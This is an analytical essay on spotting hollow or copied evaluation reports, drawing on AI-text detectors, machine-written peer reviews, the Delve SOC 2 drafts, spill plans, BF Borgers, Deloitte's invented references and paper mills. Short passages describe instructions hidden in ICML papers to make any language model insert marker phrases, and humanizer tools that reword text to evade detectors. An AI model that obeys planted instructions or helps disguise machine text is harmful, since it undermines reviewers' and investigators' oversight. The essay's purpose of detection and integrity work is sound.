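| Written by a person and polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written entirely by a person | 0% | 1% |

The second row is the most relevant to AI evaluations. A model expanded a reviewer's points from an average of about 163 words to about 679. If an evaluator had a language model write up notes from real tests, the detectors would probably label that report as AI-generated too.

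False positives on wholly human text are now very rare. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one. Each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. The false-positive rate could be higher for non-native writers, so a regulator with evaluators in many countries should check that group separately.

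The way an investigator uses a detector also affects the error rate. Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" label as well as "AI" and "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates for the "AI" label. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence results.

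Detectors' labels differ more often on published articles than the benchmarks might suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero's labels with Pangram's on 1,000 news articles, of which Pangram had labelled 500 as AI-generated and 500 as human. The labels differed on 118 articles, 108 of which GPTZero labelled as human and Pangram as AI-generated. At least one detector must have been wrong about each of the 118, unless the article mixed human and AI-generated text.

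Some writers use a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to avoid detection. When Saha and colleagues used one on fully machine-written reviews, the share that Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 45%, though it labelled most of the others "mixed". GPTZero, by contrast, flagged more of the polished human reviews after rewording, 66% compared with 3% before.

### Machine-written peer reviews

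Peer reviews are a useful comparison because a reviewer, like an evaluator, gives an expert judgement without showing all the work behind it. Language models now write or edit a large share of peer reviews.

In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Pangram, the company that published the analysis, classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi also ran the detector on human reviews from 2022, and it classified none of them as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think the 21% is probably too high, because Pangram also labels reviews as fully AI-generated when a model has expanded them from a person's points. The 2022 reviews couldn't reveal this problem, since none of them were written that way.

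*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that compared two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Pangram classified only 52% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37% for papers under the looser policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

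The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers under the ban, telling any language model given the paper to put two phrases in its review, chosen at random from about 170,000. This test flagged only about 1.5% of reviews, far fewer than Pangram or the survey suggested. But the organisers put the chance of even one false positive among roughly 53,000 reviews at 1 in 10,000. The conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the ban, so rules on drafting tools are evidently hard to enforce even when the penalty is severe.

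The pattern is similar for journals, where Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 recent reviews (49%) that Desai and colleagues collected. The rates for research papers in 2025 were lower, at 23% for ordinary computer-science papers and 43% for papers that survey earlier work, according to *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026).

### Why machine-written does not mean untested

If evaluators use language models as often as reviewers do, a detector would flag about half of all sound reports. Even if every hollow report were machine-written and the detector flagged them all, a hollow report would be only about twice as likely to be flagged as a sound one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2).

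Papers received higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement, and Emi argues from this that reviewers must have handed over their judgement as well as their wording. If evaluators did the same, their reports could be hollow even though somebody had run the tests. However, reviewers who use AI may be more generous, or may review better papers.

The ICML experiment avoids that problem because the organisers randomly moved some papers to the ban. Pangram classified 59% of the reviews of these papers as human-written, compared with 37% for similar papers under the looser policy. The average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. More machine-written text didn't lead to higher scores, although reviewers may have used the extra AI help mainly for wording.

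Machine-written text can also come from real checking. Another AI conference, AAAI, had a language model review its 2026 submissions, using tools to run code and search the web, and openly labelled the reviews as AI-written. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses and found that authors and organisers preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, although the system misread some equations and tables. An AI evaluator could use similar tools to run tests and write the report, and its logs would record what it had done.

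### False links between authors who use language models

Language models can also make unrelated authors look connected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended questions. Models from different families often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages that matched word for word. Two evaluators who had never seen each other's reports could therefore produce similar text because both had asked a model to describe the same test.

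The size of this effect is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated ones, which were bound to differ. They looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

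The original study had no human answers for comparison, so Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't tell how much more alike models are than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises creativity tests by Wenger and Kenett that did include people. The models' answers were considerably more alike than the people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in structure.

Two reports on the same test also answer the same question, so the reference set should contain sound reports on that test, including some that unrelated evaluators drafted with language models.

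Models also have their own styles. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company behind 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It and other models associated Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, among other habits. If two evaluators both drafted with Claude, stylometry might well attribute their reports to one writer.

Evaluators who use different products could have the same problem. In that test, the three best models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts written by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which come from two Chinese companies. This is probably because the two companies trained their models partly on Claude's output. Saha and colleagues also found that programs trained to recognise machine-written reviews by their style failed on reviews by models that were not in the training data. An investigator would need to measure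 false links again as evaluators moved to new models.

Language models can also hide a real connection between texts by the same author. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite a set of private peer reviews to disguise the author's style. In two other tests of the same reviews, attributions were correct about 41% of the time, but after the rewriting this fell to about 15%. Someone who wrote hollow reports for several evaluators could disguise each report in the same way.

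An investigator can avoid wrongly linking some reports by asking evaluators which tools they used for drafting and editing. If two evaluators used the same model, a similar style is almost no evidence that they shared a writer.

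## Copied reports in security auditing, accounting and industrial safety

Security auditing is perhaps the closest parallel to hollow AI evaluations. Companies that handle other firms' data often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on their security controls, such as backups and background checks on staff. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report covers how well they worked over several months. Like readers of AI evaluations, customers who read these reports can't inspect the systems themselves.

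Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. In March 2026, an anonymous group of people who worked for Delve's clients accused it of writing auditors' conclusions. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published under a pseudonym, presents their evidence. The company denies the accusation, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

### What the leaked reports had in common

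In a SOC 2 report, the client is supposed to describe its system and list its controls. The auditor is supposed to design a test for each control, record the result and write an overall opinion. Copied text in the client's part suggests only that the client used a stock description, but a copied test result raises the question of whether anyone ran the test.

The reports came from a leak. In December 2025, someone emailed a few hundred Delve clients to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver's group analysed 575 files. Of these, 494 were SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and the other 81 were forms for ISO 27001, another security standard.

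Comparing two reports side by side was not enough to reveal the copying, because company names and logos of different sizes pushed the same text onto different pages. The group therefore searched the files for exact sentences. One sentence from the client's part, about security software on staff devices, was in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies was in 492. Light rewording would have defeated exact search, but the method needs no similarity threshold and anyone with the files can repeat it.

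DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in the auditor's part of all 259 Type II reports. Some controls apply only after a particular event, and an auditor can't test them if the event never happens. According to all of the reports, the client had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. Each conclusion about incidents contained the same ungrammatical phrase, "because there no security incidents". According to another conclusion, the auditor couldn't test a control on cybersecurity insurance because no cyber incidents had occurred, even though incidents have no bearing on whether a company is insured.

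A shared template explains the missing word, but not why the same facts would be true of 259 companies. If each company independently had a 95% chance of going through the period without a significant change in key staff, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000. Even at 99% per company, it would be only about 7%. Every company would also have had to keep all its customers. Because these conclusions are claims about events, an investigator can see that they are implausible without collecting other SOC 2 reports.

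The leaked files were drafts, however. An auditor who later did the tests could have corrected any conclusion that turned out to be false.

### Where the conclusions came from

Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favourable opinion, although the client had not yet supplied a signature, a description of the company or a diagram of the system. These were hollow evaluations with conclusions written in advance, and the sections left blank for the client make the order of events unusually clear.

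Test entries in the spreadsheet also show that software wrote the auditor's pages as well as the client's. Someone had filled in one row almost entirely with the letter "g", and the resulting draft had "g" where a company's details should have been, including in the independent auditor's report. Software must have produced that part of the draft, as it did for another row filled with "sdf" and similar keystrokes. The nonsense alone isn't suspicious, because a company can reasonably use it to test its own document software.

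One client had two draft reports, made about seven hours apart on the same day in September 2025. The first had the cover of an audit firm called Accorp. The second had the cover of another firm, Accorian, but the auditor's opinion still ended with Accorp's licence number. DeepDelver had also seen a finished Accorian report for a different client, and that report had the correct number.

The same wrong licence number in both drafts is excellent evidence that whoever prepared the second reused the first. It is much weaker evidence that the controls weren't tested, because Accorian could still have tested them and corrected the number before issuing a final report.

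The template also changed over time. DeepDelver sorted the drafts by date and found runs of more than 100 with identical content, followed by a small correction that appeared in all later drafts. In early August 2025, for example, someone added "The" to the start of a sentence about organisation charts. Auditors working separately would not all make the same correction in the same week. An investigator could use such changes to date a copy, as editors of manuscripts do with scribes' mistakes. But the batches show only that someone maintained a central text, which becomes suspicious when that text includes results.

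One of the 494 reports had its own system description. The client, a subsidiary of a listed company, had replaced the stock text with a longer account that DeepDelver thought was accurate, but the tests and conclusions were still the standard ones. Many of the security measures in the new description had no matching test. The client claimed that the audit covered five areas, including privacy and confidentiality, but the report contained tests only for security.

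This exception is more revealing than many of the matches. If the results were similar only because the clients had similar systems, a client with a different description should have received at least some different tests. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be a report that describes in detail a model's new ability to operate a computer, then presents tests designed for a model that could only chat.

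### The missing comparison set

The group published no set of ordinary SOC 2 reports for comparison, and such reports share much of their wording. The AICPA prescribes their structure, auditors apply the same published criteria to every client, and much of the wording of an auditor's opinion is standard. A reader therefore can't tell how unusual it is for two reports to contain the same description of a control.

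All 494 reports came from one company's spreadsheet, so the 493 copies of a sentence are not independent pieces of evidence. They show only that nearly all these drafts drew on one template, whoever wrote it.

A better comparison would separate the effect of Delve's software from the effect of the audit firm:

| | Prepared through Delve | Prepared without Delve |
|---|---|---|
| Accorp as auditor | Most of the leaked SOC 2 drafts | Would show whether Accorp uses the same tests for all its clients |
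| Other auditors | Would show whether Delve's text always brings the same conclusions with it | Would show how much wording ordinary reports share |

If Accorp's reports for clients that didn't use Delve had the same test paragraphs, the text would probably be Accorp's own, which would support Delve's statement that auditors provide the templates. If the paragraphs appeared only in reports for Delve's clients, DeepDelver's explanation would be more likely.

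DeepDelver gives one example for the bottom left of the table, a report by the audit firm Prescient Assurance for a Delve client. The client's part of the report contained Delve's stock description, including its grammatical mistakes, but Prescient's tests and conclusions appeared to be specific to that client. An auditor could therefore use Delve's text without using stock conclusions. A single report is weak evidence, however, and DeepDelver still criticizes this one because Prescient tested only some of the security measures in the description.

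The most direct evidence of missing tests comes from comparing a report's text with facts about the audited company. Every Type II report that Accorp was to sign described an inspection of daily backups, a sample of new contractors' confidentiality agreements and a check that the board met regularly. DeepDelver's own company reportedly made no daily backups, had no contractors and held no board meetings. If so, at least the contractor test can't have happened as described, because there were no agreements to sample.

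An anonymous client's account is hard to check, though, and this one also suggests how an auditor might have been deceived. DeepDelver's company had accepted ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place. An auditor who read those minutes in good faith would have done a test and reached a false conclusion.

### Delve's defence and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* describes a different division of work, in which Delve collects evidence, gives auditors access to it and provides a draft for the customer to edit. Delve says licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It calls the claim that it uses templates for most reports misleading. It argues that similar language across reports "is expected" because clients adopt fixed sets of controls based on published standards, and says the templates it does use come from auditors.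 It describes the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers are responsible for revising.

This is a good explanation for identical lists of controls and a fair one for identical system descriptions. It is less convincing for the auditor's pages, because a customer should not edit an auditor's results and it is unclear why a draft meant for the customer contained them. According to DeepDelver, Delve had also told clients earlier that "no two audit reports are the same", which is hard to reconcile with its later argument that overlap is normal.

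Comparing the drafts with the final reports would largely settle the matter. If auditors did their tests after Delve prepared the drafts, some of the results should have changed. DeepDelver shows this comparison for two clients, whose final reports differed from the drafts only in a digital signature and some page breaks. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but doesn't say how many final reports it examined. An auditor whose tests all came out as predicted would also leave a draft unchanged. That could easily happen once or twice, but is hard to believe if hundreds of clients each pass dozens of tests.

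Delve's position shifted over the following weeks. In a second statement, it repeated that it neither fakes evidence nor signs audit reports, but offered customers free repeat audits by independent firms and promised to label its templates more clearly as guidance. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik went further, writing for the company that it had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik wrote that Delve was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work.

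These changes imply that some automation had been used in the auditors' work, which was one of the points in dispute, but they are not an admission that anyone faked an audit. Kaushik did not say what the automation had done. The free repeat audits could reveal more than any further study of the text. If new auditors tested the same controls and found them working, DeepDelver's account of Delve's clients would look exaggerated. Widespread failures would support it, provided the auditors could show that the controls had also been missing at the time of the first report.

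Kaushik also attributed the leak to an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and quoted it out of context. The statement included a screenshot of the alleged attacker copying Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet, and Kaushik said the same spreadsheet later appeared in DeepDelver's article, so Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was real but disputes what it means. Readers still have reason to be careful with documents that an opponent selected.

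The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, published in April 2026, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Delve has since become a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI systems. Delve's connection to the breach is indirect. The intruders got in through LiteLLM, a program made by BerriAI, whose security certification Delve had handled. At least one of the other lawsuits over the breach targets Mercor alone, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The complaint against Delve relies on the whistleblower's allegations but does not establish that they are true.

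A leak exposed the drafts, but part of the pattern was already public. Delve's clients can publish a "trust page" that lists their security controls. DeepDelver's group collected 322 of these pages that covered only SOC 2, and 321 of them listed the same 51 controls. Anyone could have made this comparison without the leaked documents, but it would have established little, because a company with a fixed programme would also produce identical lists. The leak supplied the auditors' pages, which clients normally share only in confidence.

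Clients could have reported the problem earlier. DeepDelver's company spent about four hours on the whole process, plus two hours per employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do the same work properly. Its staff suspected that something was wrong, but they needed the report to win customers, and DeepDelver admits that they kept quiet. Similarly, an AI developer can see how many queries an evaluator sent to its model, but it has little reason to complain if a brief test produces a favourable report.

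### Five spill plans from one contractor

In the oil industry, an accident exposed weak safety documents, and a comparison of their text followed. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil from BP's well flowed into the sea for 87 days. Companies that drilled there had to file spill response plans with the federal government. A US House subcommittee compared the plans of BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell, all written by the same contractor.

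The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, gave the results on 15 June 2010 at a hearing called *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*. The five plans had covers of different colours, but 90% of their content was identical. BP's plan and three others discussed the protection of walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for about three million years. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the hearing that including walruses was an embarrassment. BP's plan and two others listed a telephone number for the same expert, who had died in 2005.

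Markey did not explain how the subcommittee had calculated the 90%, and much of the overlap was probably harmless. The companies drilled in the same waters under the same regulations and relied on much of the same clean-up equipment. A contractor that had described that equipment well had no reason to rewrite the description for each company.

The walruses are better evidence, though of a narrower failing. They probably came from a plan for Arctic waters. One contractor wrote all the plans, so the walruses in four of them are a single mistake that the contractor copied and the four companies failed to notice. The Minerals Management Service, the government agency that approved the plans, also failed to notice it. The telephone number is similar evidence. Anyone who had called it to check that the expert was available would have learned of the death, so three companies had apparently filed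 an emergency contact that nobody had recently tried.

Neither mistake made the oil harder to clean up. A more serious problem was that the plans promised far more than the companies could do. According to BP's plan, the company could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Government scientists later estimated that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak, and that skimming vessels had collected only about 3% of the total. BP's figure came from the rated capacity of the equipment, which is a poor guide to how well it works in rough water on oil that has spread over a wide area. An investigator could have compared all five plans word by word without discovering this, and would have been more likely to discover it through a realistic exercise at sea.

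Comparing the text was still useful after the accident had shown that BP's plan was unreliable. It gave the subcommittee grounds to question four other companies that had not had a spill, because their plans contained the same assurances from the same contractor. Similarly, a regulator that proved one AI evaluation report was hollow could search for reports with matching passages and examine those first. This would be much more likely to uncover another hollow report than a search that began with no known case.

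The Minerals Management Service had received all five plans and could have compared them before the accident, but nobody there appears to have done so, or to have thought the result worth acting on.

### Copied working papers at BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that audited the accounts of hundreds of companies, copied documents that the public never saw, so an investigator who compared only published reports would have missed the copying. American auditing standards prescribe much of the wording of an auditor's published opinion on a company's accounts, so two sound opinions can match almost word for word.

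In May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged the firm and its owner with fraud. The case covered audits and reviews that companies had used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC's order, staff took working papers from earlier work for a client, changed the dates and passed them off as records of the current audit. The copies described planning meetings that never happened and approvals that nobody gave. In more than 500 filings, the firm's reports falsely stated that its audits met the required standards.

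The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban on auditing companies for SEC filings. They settled without admitting or denying the findings.

This copying is much stronger evidence of missing work than anything in a standard opinion. A record of a planning meeting should show who attended, what had changed at the client and which risks they discussed. If last year's record reappears with a new date, most likely no meeting took place. Some papers can legitimately stay the same from year to year, such as a copy of a client's long-term loan agreement, so an investigator still has to separate the records that should change from those that need not.

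Anyone with both years' papers for the same client could easily have found the copies by comparing the text. Once a program had replaced every date with a placeholder, as an investigator might do with model names and scores, the two files would have been nearly identical. The SEC could compel the firm to hand over its working papers, but investors and journalists couldn't make the comparison because they saw only the standard wording of the published opinions.

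The case also shows that an evaluator's working papers may themselves be fabricated. An AI evaluator could keep a convincing set of notes and transcripts from one project and change the model's name for the next. To detect this, an investigator would need records that the evaluator did not create, such as the developer's log of queries to the model. If the developer's servers received no queries from the evaluator on the date of a transcript, even convincing notes are weak evidence that the evaluator tested the model.

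### Invented references in a Deloitte review

A report's text can show signs other than copying that the work was not done properly. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published an assurance review by the consulting firm Deloitte. The department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to independently examine the computer system it used to penalise welfare recipients who missed their obligations. The system's legality was in question, and the review was supposed to establish whether its rules followed the law.

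Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, exposed the problem, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. He noticed that the review cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague and outside that colleague's field. The book didn't exist. Other references were also invented, and the review included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

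Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, with 127 references instead of the original 141, and agreed to return the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte also disclosed that its team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model through a service that the department licensed.

Comparing the review with Deloitte's earlier reports would probably not have exposed these mistakes. A language model can produce a new false reference each time, so there may be no second copy to find. Checking each reference against a library catalogue would have exposed them, and software can do most of that cheaply. The same check is useful for AI evaluations, which cite published tests, research papers and specific model versions. A report that cites a version the developer never made available, or a set of test questions that doesn't exist, deserves a closer look even if no other report resembles it.

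It is less clear what the false references show about the rest of Deloitte's work. Deloitte and the department both said the corrections did not change the findings or recommendations. Much of the review concerned the computer system, and a team could examine the system's rules thoroughly while letting a language model fill in the academic background. Rudge, however, argued that nobody could trust the recommendations when the authors had used a flawed method without disclosing it.

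Both positions are partly right, depending on what each false passage supported. An invented book in a list of further reading doesn't affect the technical findings. The invented quotation was more damaging because the review was meant to assess whether the system complied with the law, and the authors presented a judge's supposed words as legal evidence. If they had read the judgment, they would have noticed that the words weren't there. The quotation is therefore good evidence that they didn't read it, but it doesn't show how carefully they examined the computer system.

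## Copied and fabricated work in science publishing

Peer reviewers, like AI evaluators, don't show readers all the work behind their judgements, so a reviewer could send journals much the same comments about every paper. Investigators have compared the text of reviews and caught groups of reviewers who did this.

### Review mills

A review mill is a group of people who produce generic peer reviews, usually to gain citations to their own work. María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, a professor of management and marketing at the University of Seville, discovered one after reading an odd review published alongside a medical paper. According to Chemistry World, the reviewer had told the authors to cite recent articles "such as" two that the reviewer had co-written. Oviedo-García looked for the same sentence structure elsewhere and found 85 very similar reviews in 23 journals run by the publisher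 MDPI. The reviews had similar typos, and most of them pressed authors to cite the reviewer's work. All ten reviewers had worked together at some point. An outsider could discover this only because the journals publish reviews and the reviewers' names.

*Bad smells in reviewers' reports* (Hubert, Cabanac and Labbé, 2024) quotes Oviedo-García's conclusion that the reviewers had pasted a standard text into each review whatever the manuscript contained. *Trouble at t' (review) mill* (2025), by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, gives examples of the stock comments, such as requests for a better title, fewer keywords and more scientific findings in the abstract. Someone who had read a paper closely could still write these comments, but an editor could not learn from them whether its methods were sound.

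A review that doesn't fit the paper is better evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. Bishop describes a biochemistry paper whose reviewer asked for information it already included and for corrections to information it didn't contain. An AI evaluator who recommended a safeguard that the model already had would raise the same doubt, and a reader could notice the mistake without seeing a second report.

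Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop (2026), in *Gaming the peer review system*, studied another network, this one in gynaecological cancer research. They searched Google for stock comments from one review, which led them to 195 reviews of 170 articles. In 186 of the reviews, the reviewer suggested citing articles by a member of the network, and in 142 articles the authors complied. The researchers also read 59 reviews that other people wrote of the same articles, and rarely found the stock comments or similar citation requests in them.

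DeepDelver's group had no such comparison set for the Delve reports. In the peer-review study, the other reviewers had assessed the same articles for the same journals, so neither the subject nor a journal's form can explain the repeated comments. The researchers selected the 195 reviews for their shared wording, which accounts for part of the contrast. Even so, the comments were clearly not phrases that every reviewer in the field uses.

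### A search of 218,204 referee comments

Publishers can run the same comparison on reviews that the public never sees. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (Day, 2022) did this at SAGE Publishing, where Day was a data scientist. The study began after an editor noticed identical comments from two referees. It covered 218,204 comments on 66,815 articles, submitted through 62,794 referee accounts at 19 journals.

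Day first excluded four other journals that gave referees a set of questions, because referees often copied the questions into their answers. Day also excluded very short comments and recommendations to reject a paper, then ran six searches.

| What the search looked for | Accounts found |
|---|---|
| Identical comments | 29 |
| Comments with a high proportion of identical sentences | 58 |
| Similar comments, using MinHash | 98 |
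| Similar comments, using a search engine and several similarity scores | 204 |
| The same sentence containing the same mistake | 58 |
| Sentences like those of accounts already found | 297 |

Each search found accounts that others missed. The search-engine method found 204 accounts, but it missed 31 of the 58 that Day found by looking for shared mistakes. A referee who adapts a template may change most of the comment and leave one faulty sentence intact.

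About 0.6% of all accounts, 357 in total, had produced duplicate or partly duplicate comments. A group of 47 had repeatedly submitted the same comments as each other, and Day assumed that a paper mill controlled them. Journal records supported this, because editors had rejected some of the manuscripts these accounts reviewed as suspected paper mill submissions. The evidence against isolated pairs of accounts was much weaker, since two referees can share a template or occasionally write the same thing by chance.

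Day also removed 29 accounts whose duplication was innocent. Some belonged to editorial board members, who shared template comments or quoted a referee's words. In other cases, one person had two accounts and used the same template in both. A program that treated every match as misconduct would have wrongly flagged all of these accounts.

In an interview for Retraction Watch's *How to find evidence of paper mills using peer review comments* (2022), Day estimated that fewer than one comment in 1,000 was suspicious. Day thought a single match was most useful as a lead, because the publisher could then look up which authors had recommended that referee and who else had reviewed their work. Day also thought it would be unethical to automate findings of misconduct, even if a program never made a false detection.

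### How much reviewers normally repeat

Labbé, Hubert and colleagues measured text reuse in 148,159 public reviews from journals and conferences (*Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*). After they removed common words such as "the", 8% to 12% of reviews, depending on the collection, shared a sequence of at least ten words with another review. Only about 0.5% to 1.3% were highly similar to another review as a whole. Investigators who treated any long shared phrase as suspicious would therefore have to read about one review in ten.

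These percentages are not a clean baseline for honest reuse, because most of the reviews came from MDPI journals, where Oviedo-García had found a review mill. The researchers also found the same generic passages in reviews by different named reviewers, but they did not establish how each reviewer came to use them.

Language models add to the repetition. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that one phrase appeared in 22% of the reviews by a Claude-based reviewer, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the conference reviews used for comparison.

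*New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026) reports that the physics publisher has used the tool to screen about half a million reviews received since 2020. In nearly 2,500 of them, or about 0.5%, more than 60% of the content closely matched other reviews. When the tool flags a duplicate, the publisher's research integrity team investigates, discards the review and appoints new reviewers.

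The publisher can replace a duplicate review without proving that the reviewer never read the manuscript, because either way the journal lacks an assessment of that particular paper. The journal would need much stronger evidence to accuse the reviewer of fraud.

### Paper mills and attempts to hide copying

Paper mills sell fake papers to people who want to be listed as authors. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers appeared over 20 years and that about 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from mills. Mills probably write this quickly by changing the technical terms in templates of ready-made sentences.

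Other people rely on the results of fabricated papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

A program can find plain copying by comparing abstracts. In 2008, Mounir Errami, Harold Garner and colleagues did this for a sample of 62,213 records in Medline, an American index of biomedical papers, and checked the closest matches by hand. They classed 1.35% as duplicates of a paper by at least one of the same authors, and another 0.04% as possible plagiarism because they closely matched a paper by entirely different authors. The manual check was necessary because some duplicates are legitimate, such as when several journals agree to publish the same guideline.

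Authors who expect a plagiarism check can run copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov call the results "tortured phrases", such as "work process motor" for "workflow engine". The software lowers the measured overlap with the original but leaves phrases that a specialist would never choose.

The three researchers found the first examples by chance, then searched for more papers containing them. By May 2021 they had listed 30 phrases and searched for them in a large academic search engine. Cabanac and colleagues also built the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches the scientific literature for such phrases. A person then checks each paper it flags.

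*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) shows why the manual check is needed. It quotes many tortured phrases to discuss them, so its author expected the screener to flag it.

New tortured phrases are harder to find automatically. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of them, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. Whether a phrase is wrong can depend on its context, so experts still need to check the method's output.

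A tortured phrase is good evidence that somebody disguised existing text, but the research may still be real, because a scientist could do a real experiment and plagiarise only the introduction. Investigators will probably find fewer of these phrases as people switch to language models, which can reword a passage without mangling the technical terms.

### Wrong gene sequences

The cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé found papers by different authors that contained the same wrong gene sequences. To study what a gene does, researchers often switch it off with a short strand of genetic material that matches part of it. They compare the result with that of a control strand, which should match no human gene. Papers usually print both sequences, so anyone can look them up in a public database.

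Each position in a 20-letter sequence can hold one of four letters, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. Two teams would almost never arrive at the same wrong sequence by chance. But scientists legitimately reuse sequences from earlier papers, and a team could copy an error that way.

A wrong sequence is unusually informative because the experiment often couldn't have worked as described. If the printed strand doesn't match the gene named in the paper, it should not have switched that gene off. If the supposed control matches a real gene, it may have affected the cells too. Most of the shared errors discussed earlier, such as a misspelt name, would not have affected the tests. A comparable mistake in AI evaluation would be two reports describing the same impossible procedure, such as showing images to a model that accepts only text.

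The authors may still have done the experiment with the right strand and printed the wrong sequence. Scancar and colleagues accept that genuine research can contain such errors. The order sent to the strand's manufacturer would help settle the question, because it lists the sequence the laboratory bought.

### A classifier for cancer papers

Scancar, Byrne, Causeur and Barnett tested whether a program could recognise paper-mill products from their titles and abstracts alone. They collected 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had labelled as coming from paper mills, and 2,202 presumed genuine papers. They trained a language model called BERT on 70% of these papers and kept the rest for tuning and testing. BERT estimated the probability that each sentence came from a mill, and the program averaged these probabilities to score the paper.

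The researchers then tested the classifier on the papers they had held back and on a separate set, whose suspect papers came from lists by experts who look for manipulated images.

| Test set | Suspect papers caught | Presumed genuine papers wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 91% |
| Image experts' papers | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 93% |

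When the researchers ran the classifier on about 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, it flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

It does not follow that mills wrote a tenth of all cancer papers. Let p be the true share from paper mills, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share it flags is then:

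ps + (1 − p)f

Setting this equal to 9.87% gives p = (0.0987 − f) / (s − f). With the error rates from the Retraction Watch test, p is about 6.7% and the classifier's precision is 59%. With those from the image experts' set, p is about 10.4% and precision is 92%. A difference of 3.5 percentage points in the false-positive rate therefore changes the share of wrong flags from about two in five to fewer than one in ten. Scancar and colleagues estimate a precision of about 70%, assuming that 10% of papers come from mills.

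Both calculations assume that the classifier would wrongly flag ordinary papers as rarely as it flagged the presumed genuine ones, which may be optimistic. To avoid including undetected fakes, the researchers chose the presumed genuine papers from four leading journals, from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and from the most cited Taiwanese work. An honest but routine paper from a small hospital might look more like a paper-mill product than any of these.

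The problem is most serious for China, where the classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers. Only 101 of the 2,202 presumed genuine papers came from Chinese institutions, and all 101 appeared in the four leading journals. Scancar and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that 90% of the papers the classifier missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all papers in the tests. They argue that a program that simply reacted to Chinese writing habits would not have missed so many of them.

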